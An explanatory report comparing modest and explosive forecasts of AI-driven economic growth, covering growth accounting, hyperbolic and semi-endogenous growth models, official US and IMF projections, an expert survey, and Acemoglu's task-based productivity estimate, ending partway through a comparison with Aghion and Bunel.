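# Hyperbolic versus modest economic growth forecasts and the evidence on whether AI will accelerate productivity

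## Growth rates, productivity and the range of forecasts

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that a country, or the whole world, produces. Economists state it as a percentage per year, adjusted for inflation. Output in the United States grows at about 2 per cent a year. Forecasters disagree about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change that rate. Some expect AI to add a little to growth for some years, much as electricity and computers did. Others expect machines to take over most work, including research, so that growth keeps accelerating.

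AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gathered forecasts published in the three years after the launch of ChatGPT. They range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year over the next decade. The US economy produces about $32 trillion a year. After ten years, that would rise to $39 trillion with annual growth of 2 per cent, or to about $4,400 trillion with annual growth of 30 per cent.

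### The forecasts

The forecast from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, is near the bottom of the range. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average US growth of 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2036. That includes a productivity boost from AI of 0.1 percentage point a year, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, a summary by AEI, a Washington think tank. Columbia Gorge News reported that Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, would now include a larger boost. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a smaller one. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimates that AI will add no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 per cent a year, to total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do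 not explain.

Several estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth lie between half a percentage point and three points. The median economist in a 2025–26 survey expected total US growth of 2.5 per cent a year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The top of the OECD's range is 1.3 points a year, a figure that Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) applies to the US economy. In 2023, Goldman Sachs forecast 1.5 points, according to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) calls total growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

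Some higher figures have few precedents in rich countries. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled three paths for the US economy to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. On the most extreme path, output grows by 15.4 per cent in a year. Moll and Imas's article cites growth figures of 10 to 15 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 30 per cent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) examined how likely global growth is to exceed 30 per cent a year at some time before 2100.

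| Source and date | Economy | Quantity | Figure | Extra growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2025 | US | TFP | at most 0.66% in total over ten years | below 0.07 |
| CBO, 2026, as reported by AEI | US | productivity | 0.1 point a year to 2036 | 0.1 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025–26 | US | GDP | 2.5% a year | about 0.5 |
| OECD, as applied by Conversable Economist, 2026 | US | GDP | up to 1.3 points a year | up to 1.3 |
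| Goldman Sachs, 2023, as listed by Cunningham | US | labour productivity | 1.5 points a year | 1.5 |
| Moll and Imas, 2026 | advanced economies | GDP | 4–5% a year | 2–3 |
| Korinek and colleagues, 2026 | US | GDP in 2030, three scenarios | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% | 0.4, 3.4 or 13.4 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024, as quoted by Moll and Imas | not stated | economic growth | 30% a year or more | about 28 or more |
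| Davidson, 2021 | world | gross world product | over 30% a year, as a threshold | about 27 or more |

The last column assumes that growth without AI is 2 per cent in the US and other rich countries and 3 per cent in the world. The rows are still not directly comparable, because Korinek and colleagues describe a single year, 2030, while Acemoglu describes a ten-year total and Davidson asks about any year in the rest of the century. AI Frontiers had to make a similar compromise to draw the whole range on one chart. It applied every growth rate to US output, although the research institute Epoch AI's estimate is for the world and the consultancy McKinsey's is for 47 countries.

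### What the figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all goods and services that a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the world. Growth rates for both are adjusted for inflation here. GDP leaves out most of what people do for themselves at home, so it counts little of the benefit when someone uses a chatbot to plan a holiday or understand a medical letter.

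Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so GDP grows at about the growth rate of labour productivity plus the growth rate of hours. CBO's projections use a similar measure, output per member of the potential labour force. Output per hour can rise for two reasons. Workers may have more equipment, buildings and software, or better methods may yield more from the same labour and capital. The second part is called total factor productivity (TFP). Statisticians cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as what remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. It therefore also includes any errors in measuring them.

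The standard formula starts from output Y, capital K, hours H and TFP, written A:

Y = A · K^α · H^(1−α)

Here α is the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Dividing by hours and taking growth rates gives the growth accounting identity:

growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital per hour

In Korinek and colleagues' baseline, an economy without AI, TFP grows by 1 per cent a year and the capital share is 40 per cent. If capital per hour grows by 1.67 per cent a year, it adds 0.4 × 1.67 = 0.67 percentage points to labour productivity growth. Together with TFP growth, that makes labour productivity growth 1.67 per cent. With hours growing by a third of a per cent, GDP grows by 2 per cent.

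In this example capital per hour and output per hour grow at the same rate, as they tend to do over long periods, because a richer economy invests more. A gain in TFP therefore leads to further investment. If AI raised TFP growth from 1 to 2 per cent, labour productivity would grow by 2.67 per cent at first and by 3.33 per cent once capital had caught up. Each extra point of TFP growth eventually adds 1.67 points to labour productivity growth, which is the TFP figure divided by labour's 60 per cent share of income. Anthropic's researchers estimated that current AI models could add 1.8 points a year to US labour productivity growth. They used the same conversion in reverse, and TIME reported their estimate as equal to 1.1 points of TFP.

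A forecast of TFP growth looks smaller than a forecast of GDP growth even when both make the same assumptions about the technology. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, measured TFP grows by 7.3 per cent in the year to 2030 and GDP by 15.4 per cent. Much of the difference comes from a capital stock 56 per cent larger than it would be without AI. But converting TFP forecasts to GDP does little to close the gap in the table. Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent TFP gain over ten years becomes a GDP gain of about 1.1 per cent, or around a tenth of a percentage point a year. The highest forecast is several hundred times the lowest, and differences in definition account for a factor of about two.

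### Level effects and growth effects

A technology can raise output once, which economists call a level effect, or raise the rate at which output grows, which they call a growth effect. If a new tool makes the whole economy 10 per cent more productive and firms take ten years to adopt it, growth is about 1 percentage point higher in each of those years. Growth then returns to its old rate, but output stays 10 per cent higher than it would have been. A growth effect of 1 point looks the same for the first ten years but continues after that. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year, after thirty years the level effect leaves output 10 per cent higher and the growth effect leaves it 34 per cent higher.

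Most forecasts cover about ten years, so they cannot distinguish between the two cases. Conversable Economist converts the OECD's upper figure of 1.3 percentage points into $416 billion of extra US output after one year and about $4.16 trillion, or 13 per cent, after ten. That calculation does not show what growth will be in the eleventh year. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey looked further ahead. They expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year if AI progress was very rapid, compared with 2.5 per cent on their ordinary expectations. The extra percentage point would make the US economy 25 per cent larger by 2050.

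AI Frontiers compares a ten-year total with an annual rate when it describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu and the economist Anton Korinek. The ratio comes from dividing 18 per cent, the highest annual growth rate in Korinek's scenarios with Donghyun Suh, by 0.71 per cent, the ten-year gain in an early draft of Acemoglu's paper. On a yearly basis the difference is about 250-fold.

For this reason, Moll and Imas recommend starting with levels, by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Twice as rich means growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Ten times as rich means 16.6 per cent a year, a rate that would make people a hundred times as rich after 30 years. The exercise also helps in interpreting looser predictions. Moll and Imas take a remark by the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas about "economic doublings" in the 2030s to mean growth of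 100 per cent a year. But two doublings within the decade would need only about 15 per cent a year, which is still far outside the experience of any rich country.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Both kinds of effect leave the economy growing at a constant percentage rate in the end. Growth at a constant rate is exponential, and each doubling takes as long as the one before. At 3 per cent, roughly the current rate for the world, a doubling takes 23 years. The more radical forecasts rest on a different pattern, in which the rate itself rises as the economy gets larger. The simplest equation for it is

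dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

where y is output, t is time, s is a constant that sets the scale, and B measures the strength of the feedback from the size of the economy to its growth. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s · y^B. If B is zero, output drops out and growth is exponential. If B is greater than zero, a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms, and growth is hyperbolic. The usual explanation for such feedback is that a larger economy supports more people or machines that look for new ideas, and the ideas make it larger still.

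A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. This follows from the behaviour of 1/g, which falls by exactly B every year under the equation. It starts at 1 divided by today's growth rate, so it reaches zero, and the growth rate becomes infinite, after

1/(B · g) years

If g is 3 per cent and B is 0.55, about the value David Roodman fitted to the long history of world output, the date is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, away. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so each doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the one before. The first takes about 19 years, the second 13 and the third 9. After six doublings, which take about 54 years, the economy is 64 times its original size and is growing by about 30 per cent a year. At a constant 3 per cent, it would be about five times its original size.

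Growth on the hyperbolic path stays moderate for most of those 54 years, reaching 4.4 per cent after the first doubling and 6.4 per cent after the second. Under the same formula, growth can rise from 3 to 30 per cent in ten years only if 1/g falls from 33.3 to 3.3. This requires a B of 3, more than five times the value in the example. The most aggressive forecasts, of 30 per cent growth by the mid-2030s, therefore depend on AI making the feedback much stronger than it has been.

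The equation reaches infinity at a date called its singularity, where it stops describing the world. No serious author expects infinite output. Energy, materials and land are finite, and they also limit exponential growth, though later. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says another century of growth at 3.5 per cent would make the world economy some 30 times its present size. Morris thinks this impossible without profound changes in how people produce things. The dispute is about whether growth will speed up by a large factor before some limit constrains it. Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth" is 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present world rate. At that pace, the world economy would double every two to three years.

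Some participants in this dispute have bet money on a lower threshold. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US GDP per person is at least 15 per cent above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Using the earlier peak excludes rebounds from recessions, and only human beings count towards the population. MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, so it breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 per cent. A single jump in output would win the bet for MacAskill's side, even if growth did not keep accelerating.

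## Why most forecasters expect growth of about 2 per cent

Forecasters who expect AI to change growth only slightly start from the historical record. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) estimates that US income per person has grown at a stable rate of roughly 2 per cent a year over the past 150 years. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises almost twentyfold in 150. Americans acquired electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet over that period, but none of these permanently raised the growth rate.

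An earlier paper by Jones, *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), illustrates how steady US growth has been. Jones fitted a constant-growth trend to US income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The projection was only about 5 per cent off the actual 1987 figure, despite the Great Depression and the Second World War.

Forecasters who extrapolate from past growth treat AI as the latest in a series of inventions that keep growth going. On this view, the 2 per cent trend already includes the effect of new technologies as important as electricity, and the economy would grow more slowly without AI or something like it. But extrapolation does not explain why growth was steady, so it cannot be used to judge when the steadiness might end. Economists use a model of how research contributes to growth to address that question.

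### A model in which ideas get harder to find

The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States grew about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, but the economic growth rate did not rise. Some growth theories of the time implied that it should also have risen about fivefold, because they assumed each researcher adds the same percentage to technology every year. Jones proposed instead that percentage improvements become harder to achieve as technology advances. In this account, which economists call semi-endogenous growth theory, growth comes from research within the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

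The central equation, the idea production function, relates the growth rate of technology to the amount of research:

g = θ · R^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, usually measured as TFP, and g is its growth rate. R is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if it is lower, progress less than doubles because some researchers repeat others' work. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. If β is 0, the denominator is 1 and a fixed number of researchers produces constant growth. If β is greater than 0, the same number of researchers produces smaller percentage improvements as technology advances.

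Growth can stay constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. When research effort grows by n per cent a year, the top grows by λn per cent and the bottom by βg per cent. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn / β

Long-run growth is therefore proportional to the growth of research effort. Having more researchers makes a country's technology more advanced, but that technology keeps growing at a constant rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing too.

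Suppose that λ is 1, β is 3 and research effort grows by 4 per cent a year. Technology then improves by 4/3, or 1.33, per cent a year. If labour receives 60 per cent of national income, output per hour grows by 1.33/0.6, or 2.2, per cent a year once capital has caught up. Growth also returns to these rates after a disturbance. If technology grew by 2 per cent a year, the bottom of the fraction would grow by 6 per cent and the top by only 4, so technology growth would slow until it returned to 1.33 per cent.

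A one-time doubling of the number of researchers would at first double the growth rate of technology. But each improvement of 1 per cent makes the next one 3 per cent harder, so the extra growth fades. Technology eventually ends up 26 per cent more advanced than it would otherwise have been, since 2^(1/3) is 1.26, and grows at the same rate as before. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the growth rate of technology would fall from 1.33 to 0.67 per cent a year within 25 years and to 0.44 per cent within 50. A new research tool that gave every scientist a one-time doubling in productivity would have the same effect as doubling their number. To raise growth permanently, AI would have to make research effort grow faster year after year, as it might if AI systems became researchers.

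### How fast research gets harder

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For various measures of technological progress, they calculated research productivity, which is the growth rate of the measure divided by the research effort behind it. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

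Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or about 35 per cent growth a year. Sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in crop yields, medicine and listed US firms. Research effort rose steeply while growth stayed level or fell.

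Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or by about 4.3 per cent a year, while productivity growth fell to a little over half its former rate. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5.1 per cent a year. At that pace it halves every 13 or 14 years, so research effort must double just as often to keep growth constant.

β is the annual decline in research productivity divided by the annual growth of technology. For the whole economy this is 5.1 divided by about 1.65, or 3.1. Each time technology doubles, research effort therefore has to rise by a factor of 2^3.1, or about 8.6, to keep technology growing at the same rate. Research productivity fell even faster for computer chips, by 6.8 per cent a year, but β is only 0.2 because chips improved by 35 per cent a year.

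The estimate for the whole economy is less certain than the one for chips. It attributes all productivity growth to formal research, although firms also improve through better management, experience and trade, and any errors in measured TFP carry over into it. It also assumes that λ is 1. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1 and a smaller β fits the same data, but this matters little for forecasts of steady growth, which depend only on the ratio of λ to β. The direction of the finding is hard to dispute, because Americans kept their growth rate roughly constant while increasing their research effort more than twentyfold. A forecaster who extrapolates the 2 per cent trend is therefore assuming that research effort will keep multiplying.

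### Slower population growth and Gordon's great inventions

Research effort grew by more than 4 per cent a year because a rising share of people worked in research and each generation was better educated than the last. Neither trend can last for ever. The share of people in research, for example, cannot pass 100 per cent. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones concluded that US growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years and could slow markedly. New researchers from China and India, where few people did advanced research until recently, may postpone the slowdown.

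Once the research share stops rising, research effort can grow only as fast as the population. World population grew by about 2 per cent a year in the late 1960s and grows by less than 1 per cent now, and the United Nations expects it to peak in the 2080s. If λ is 1 and β is 3, research effort growing by 0.9 per cent a year raises TFP by 0.3 per cent a year and output per hour by 0.5 per cent. On these assumptions, growth of 2 per cent is an optimistic forecast for the distant future.

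The economist Robert Gordon also expects slow growth, for historical reasons. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century changed daily life in ways that can happen only once. Electric light replaced lamps and candles. Piped water ended the daily work of carrying water into the house. The top speed of ordinary travel rose from that of a horse to that of a jet airliner, and it has not risen since the late 1950s. By Gordon's figures, US TFP grew by 1.89 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.57 per cent from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to 1.03 per cent in the decade to 2004, as firms adopted the internet, then fell to 0.40 per cent in the next decade.

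Gordon also expects growth to be slowed by what he calls headwinds, including an ageing population, public debt, rising inequality and a levelling-off in education. He forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.2 per cent a year between 2015 and 2040, and output per person by 0.8 per cent.

Gordon explains well why growth was so fast in the middle of the twentieth century, but his argument is a weaker basis for a forecast. Some gains, such as those from indoor plumbing, can happen only once, but new technologies can raise output in other ways. His figures also show TFP growth varying more than fourfold between periods, which fits poorly with the idea that a stable force holds growth at 2 per cent. Income per person grew more smoothly partly because of other changes, such as women moving into paid work.

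### Official forecasts

Government forecasters build their projections from separate assumptions about how many people will work and how much each will produce. CBO (2025) uses a growth model of the type Robert Solow devised in the 1950s, in which potential output depends on labour, capital and TFP. Potential output is what the economy can sustain when people and equipment are in normal use. In its February 2026 projections, CBO projects that potential output will grow by 2.1 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030 and by 1.8 per cent a year from 2031 to 2036. It expects actual growth to average 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 onwards.

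In CBO's (2026) projections, firms' wider use of generative AI speeds up productivity growth, while an ageing population holds back the supply of labour. The agency expects the US population to grow by 0.3 per cent a year, half the rate it projected a year earlier (Bove 2026). It also expects AI to make output 1 per cent larger in 2036 than it would otherwise be, which amounts to about 0.1 percentage point of extra growth a year. Lawder and Cowan (2026) pointed out that such a small gain weakens the Trump administration's argument that AI justifies lower interest rates.

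CBO's 1.8 per cent is growth in total output, whereas the historical 2 per cent is growth per person. Population growth of 0.3 per cent a year leaves about 1.5 per cent per person. CBO therefore expects income per person to grow more slowly than it has over the past 150 years, even with help from AI. An error of several tenths of a point would not be unusual. For 2026 alone, CBO gives a two-thirds chance that growth will fall between 0.5 and 3.9 per cent, a range of 3.4 percentage points, while it expects AI to add about 0.1 point a year.

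The Trump administration is more optimistic. *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (White House, 2026) forecasts average growth of 3.0 per cent a year through 2036 and compares the components of that growth with those of earlier periods.

| Contribution to US growth, points a year | 1953–2019 | 2007–2019 | 2019–mid-2025 | Forecast, mid-2025–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population aged 16 and over | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
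| Share of them in the labour force | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Share of the labour force with a job | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Length of the working week | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Output per hour, nonfarm business | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Adjustment from business to whole economy | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The printed components of the forecast add up to 2.8, and the White House attributes the difference from the total to rounding. The total matches the average for 1953 to 2019, but population growth contributes 0.9 points less than it did then. Output per hour therefore has to grow by 2.9 per cent a year, compared with 2.1 per cent in the earlier period. The White House attributes the faster growth to deregulation, tax cuts that encourage investment, and AI, but does not say how much each would contribute. It cites 1948 to 1963 as the last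 long period of such growth. Since the administration and CBO both expect the population to grow slowly, most of the difference between their forecasts must come from productivity.

The table also contains some early evidence against Gordon's forecast. Business output per hour grew by 1.9 per cent a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2025, faster than the 1.2 per cent he forecast for the economy as a whole. Even after allowing for the slower growth of government productivity in the official accounts, the period does not fit a continuing slowdown.

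In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast global growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) forecast 3.0 and 3.4 per cent. The October forecast for the United States is 2.3 per cent in both years. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026) gives 1.8 per cent for advanced economies and 4.4 per cent for emerging and developing ones in 2027.

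AI enters these short-range forecasts mainly through spending on data centres and computers, which counts towards GDP when it takes place, whether or not AI later makes anyone more productive. The IMF expects imports of equipment to offset part of the US gain, as Khaleej Times reported. Private forecasts are close to the official ones. Economists surveyed by Bloomberg in August 2026 expected annualised US growth of 2.5 per cent in the third quarter and 2 to 2.2 per cent in each later quarter to the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *Economists boost US growth forecasts for third quarter* (2026). Economists put the underlying trend at around 2 per cent in October, according to *US growth boosted by AI, but no sign of a turning point* (2026).

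### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute asked what people would expect if AI became far more capable than it is now, which official forecasts do not cover. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Participants took eight hours on average and gave written reasons for their answers.

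They considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs of five days' length, and driverless taxis can go wherever human drivers can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It completes years of research in months or days, and robots can assist in any home or factory.

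An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not firms had adopted it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent.

Respondents then forecast average annual growth for 2025–29 and 2045–49, first based on their own expectations about AI and then assuming each scenario came true. The table gives the median forecasts, and its last column shows the range from the median low estimate to the median high estimate. Respondents thought growth had a 10 per cent chance of falling below their low estimate and a 10 per cent chance of exceeding their high estimate.

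| Group | Own expectation, 2025–29 | Own expectation, 2045–49 | Rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 | Range for rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

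The economists' 2.5 per cent is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute compared it with. Even in the rapid scenario, no group's median comes near the 30 per cent a year that Davidson calls explosive growth. The economists' 3.5 per cent allows for a large fall in the number of people at work. They expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to drop from about 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, while output per hour grew by 4.0 per cent a year, about twice its present rate.

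In their written answers, economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to the time firms take to absorb a new technology. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

The institute's researchers used the answers to break down the total variation in forecasts for 2025–29. About 84 per cent came from each economist's own uncertainty about the future, 16 per cent from economists expecting different growth in the same AI scenario, and only 0.3 per cent from disagreement about which scenario was likely. The researchers concluded that experts disagree mainly about AI's economic effects and much less about its capabilities. By contrast, Cunningham had argued that the dispute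 is about how capable AI will become.

Disagreement about AI capabilities plays a small role partly because the median economist thought that rapid progress would add only about a percentage point to growth in the late 2020s. An economist at the lower quartile gave the rapid scenario a 6.7 per cent chance, and one at the upper quartile gave it 20 per cent, but this difference changes expected growth by little more than a tenth of a point. Growth forecasts within the rapid scenario differed by 1.6 points between the quartiles, from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent. Disagreement about capabilities would matter much more among people who expect rapid progress to add 10 or 20 points.

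The institute's researchers acknowledge that their respondents and scenarios may not represent the most extreme views in the AI industry. They invited 4,866 experts and kept 121 in the final sample, including only two of the well-known economists they had sought. They weighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which corrects for some differences between participants and non-participants but not for differences in opinion about AI. The rapid scenario also combines abilities that may arrive separately. Many respondents who departed from its description assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, so some apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about what AI and robots will be able to do.

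The researchers also raise the possibility that respondents anchored on past growth rates, which the survey's web page displayed prominently, and may have adjusted too little from them. This is difficult to check, because economists who were anchored and economists who had good reasons to trust the historical record would both forecast about 2.5 per cent. Respondents to a related survey in February 2026 thought rapid AI progress more likely, yet their economic forecasts hardly differed. Anchoring would explain this, but so would the belief that AI capabilities have little effect on growth within a few years.

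### Constant growth as an assumption

David Roodman, whose long-run growth estimates appeared in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), argues that standard models yield constant growth only because economists assume it. In Solow's model, investment alone cannot keep income per person growing, because each additional machine adds less output than the last. Income keeps growing only because TFP rises at a rate the economist chooses, and that choice determines much of the growth forecast. CBO's projections, for example, have TFP growing by an average of 0.82 per cent a year in the late 2020s and by 1.1 per cent in the late 2040s, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

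The semi-endogenous model explains TFP growth, but its long-run growth is constant only if research effort grows at a constant rate, which economists again have to assume. Suppose instead that the population is constant and that research effort rises in proportion to output, because richer laboratories can afford better equipment. With a capital share of 40 per cent, each 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually raises output, and therefore research effort, by 1.67 per cent. If λ is 1, the numerator in the idea production function then grows 1.67 times as fast as technology, while the denominator grows β times as fast. Growth keeps accelerating if β is below 1.67, fades towards zero if β is above 1.67, and stays constant only if β is exactly 1.67, a value economists have no particular reason to expect.

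The objection means that the theory gives no reason to expect 2 per cent growth rather than any other rate, so the case for 2 per cent has to come from evidence. It does not directly support forecasts of explosive growth, because with the β of 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found, growth in this version of the model would fade. Defenders of steady growth can answer that their assumption fits the past 150 years, in which Americans became much richer without having larger families. Roodman looks further back, to the millennia when more output fed more people, who produced more ideas.

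## Estimating AI's ten-year contribution task by task

Most economists who forecast how much AI itself will add to output over the next ten years build the figure up from individual tasks, since long-run trends and models of research do not show it. They estimate how much of an economy's work AI could help with, how much of that work firms will use it for, and how much money those firms will save. This method has produced Acemoglu's very low forecast and some forecasts ten times as high.

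### Hulten's theorem

In a task-based model, output comes from many separate tasks, such as drafting letters, laying bricks and checking invoices, each done by people or machines. Suppose that checking invoices accounts for 2 per cent of GDP and a new program cuts its cost by 10 per cent. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.2 per cent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.2 per cent. Adding up such gains over all tasks gives a version of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

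gain in TFP ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

The formula ignores side effects, such as workers changing jobs and prices shifting. This is justified for small improvements in a competitive economy, because firms already use workers and machines roughly where they are worth most, so moving a few elsewhere gains or loses almost nothing. For large improvements, the formula is only an approximation. It applies equally whether AI replaces a worker or helps the worker finish sooner, because the result depends only on the size of the saving.

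The theorem explains how an impressive technology can have only a small forecast effect on output. Copywriters make up about 0.17 per cent of the US workforce, according to AI Frontiers. If they earn average wages, having AI do all their work for free would raise output by only about 0.1 per cent.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu begins with the share of work that AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues had asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate how exposed 19,265 tasks from a database of US occupations were to language models, image recognition and software that developers might build on them. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it. Weighted by wages, exposed tasks make up 20 per cent of US work, and he assumes the same share for GDP.

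Firms will not use AI for every task it can do, because it may cost more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues found that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of the tasks exposed to computer vision, which is software that interprets images. Acemoglu applies this figure to all exposed tasks because he had no similar estimate for language models. By his estimate, AI affects 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 per cent, of GDP within ten years.

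He takes the cost saving from two experiments, one conducted online with recruited professionals and one inside a customer service company. AI made the professionals 40 per cent faster at short writing tasks and the customer service staff about 14 per cent faster, an average of 27 per cent. This is a saving on labour, which accounts for 53.5 per cent of costs in the exposed work, so the saving on all costs is 14.4 per cent. The full calculation is

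0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

The gain in TFP is therefore 0.66 per cent over ten years in the published version of the paper. The 2024 working paper put labour's share of costs at 57 per cent and so gave a gain of 0.71 per cent, which many summaries still quote.

Acemoglu tested how higher inputs would change his estimate of a 0.66 per cent gain in TFP. Adding a third experiment, in which programmers finished a task 56 per cent faster, raises the gain to 0.89 per cent. Assuming that firms can profitably automate 30 per cent of exposed tasks raises it to about 0.9 per cent. If firms invest as heavily as in earlier kinds of automation, the 0.66 per cent gain in TFP becomes a 1.56 per cent gain in GDP, but the extra investment comes out of consumption. Acemoglu regards 0.66 per cent as an upper bound, partly because firms have to reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology.

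### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu also thinks the experiments covered tasks that are unusually easy for AI to learn. He defines an easy task as one with an outcome that people can observe reliably and a simple link between actions and that outcome. Writing a standard piece of code is easy in this sense, because the code either runs or crashes. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard because the answer depends on the patient's history and many rare conditions, and no large, reliable set of records shows which diagnoses were right. An AI system has to learn mainly from what doctors usually do, so Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as an average doctor.

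Acemoglu's team sorted 4,089 exposed tasks into the two groups, partly by hand and partly with a statistical model. Tasks described with verbs such as "count" and "transcribe" tended to be easy, and those with verbs such as "advise", "hire" and "care" tended to be hard. About 73 per cent of exposed work, weighted by wages, was easy. For the rest, he assumes that AI saves 7 per cent of labour costs, half the effect in the customer service experiment. This lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain in TFP to 0.53 per cent.

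Acemoglu makes clear that the 7 per cent is a guess, but the argument behind it is harder to dismiss. The argument does not depend on how difficult people find a task, so rapid progress in programming, where a computer can test the result, is consistent with it. Large savings in diagnosis, teaching or management would be better evidence against it. Korinek, whose scenarios include growth of 18 per cent a year, rejects the division of tasks into two groups. According to AI Frontiers, he thinks tasks lie on a continuous scale of difficulty and that AI will keep moving up it.

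The dispute has little effect on Acemoglu's total. The gain would be 0.48 per cent if AI saved nothing on hard tasks and 0.66 per cent if it saved as much on them as on easy tasks. The total would change much more if AI became useful in the 80 per cent of work that Acemoglu does not count as exposed.

### How other economists reach larger figures

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and obtained a gain about ten times as large. Changing Acemoglu's inputs to theirs one at a time shows where the difference comes from:

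- Raising the exposed share from 20 to 60 per cent increases the ten-year gain from 0.66 to 2.0 per cent.
- Raising the share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate from 23 to 50 per cent increases it to 4.3 per cent.
- Raising the labour saving from 27 to 40 per cent increases it to 6.4 per cent.
- Using the working paper's labour share of 57 per cent increases it to 6.8 per cent, or 0.68 points a year.

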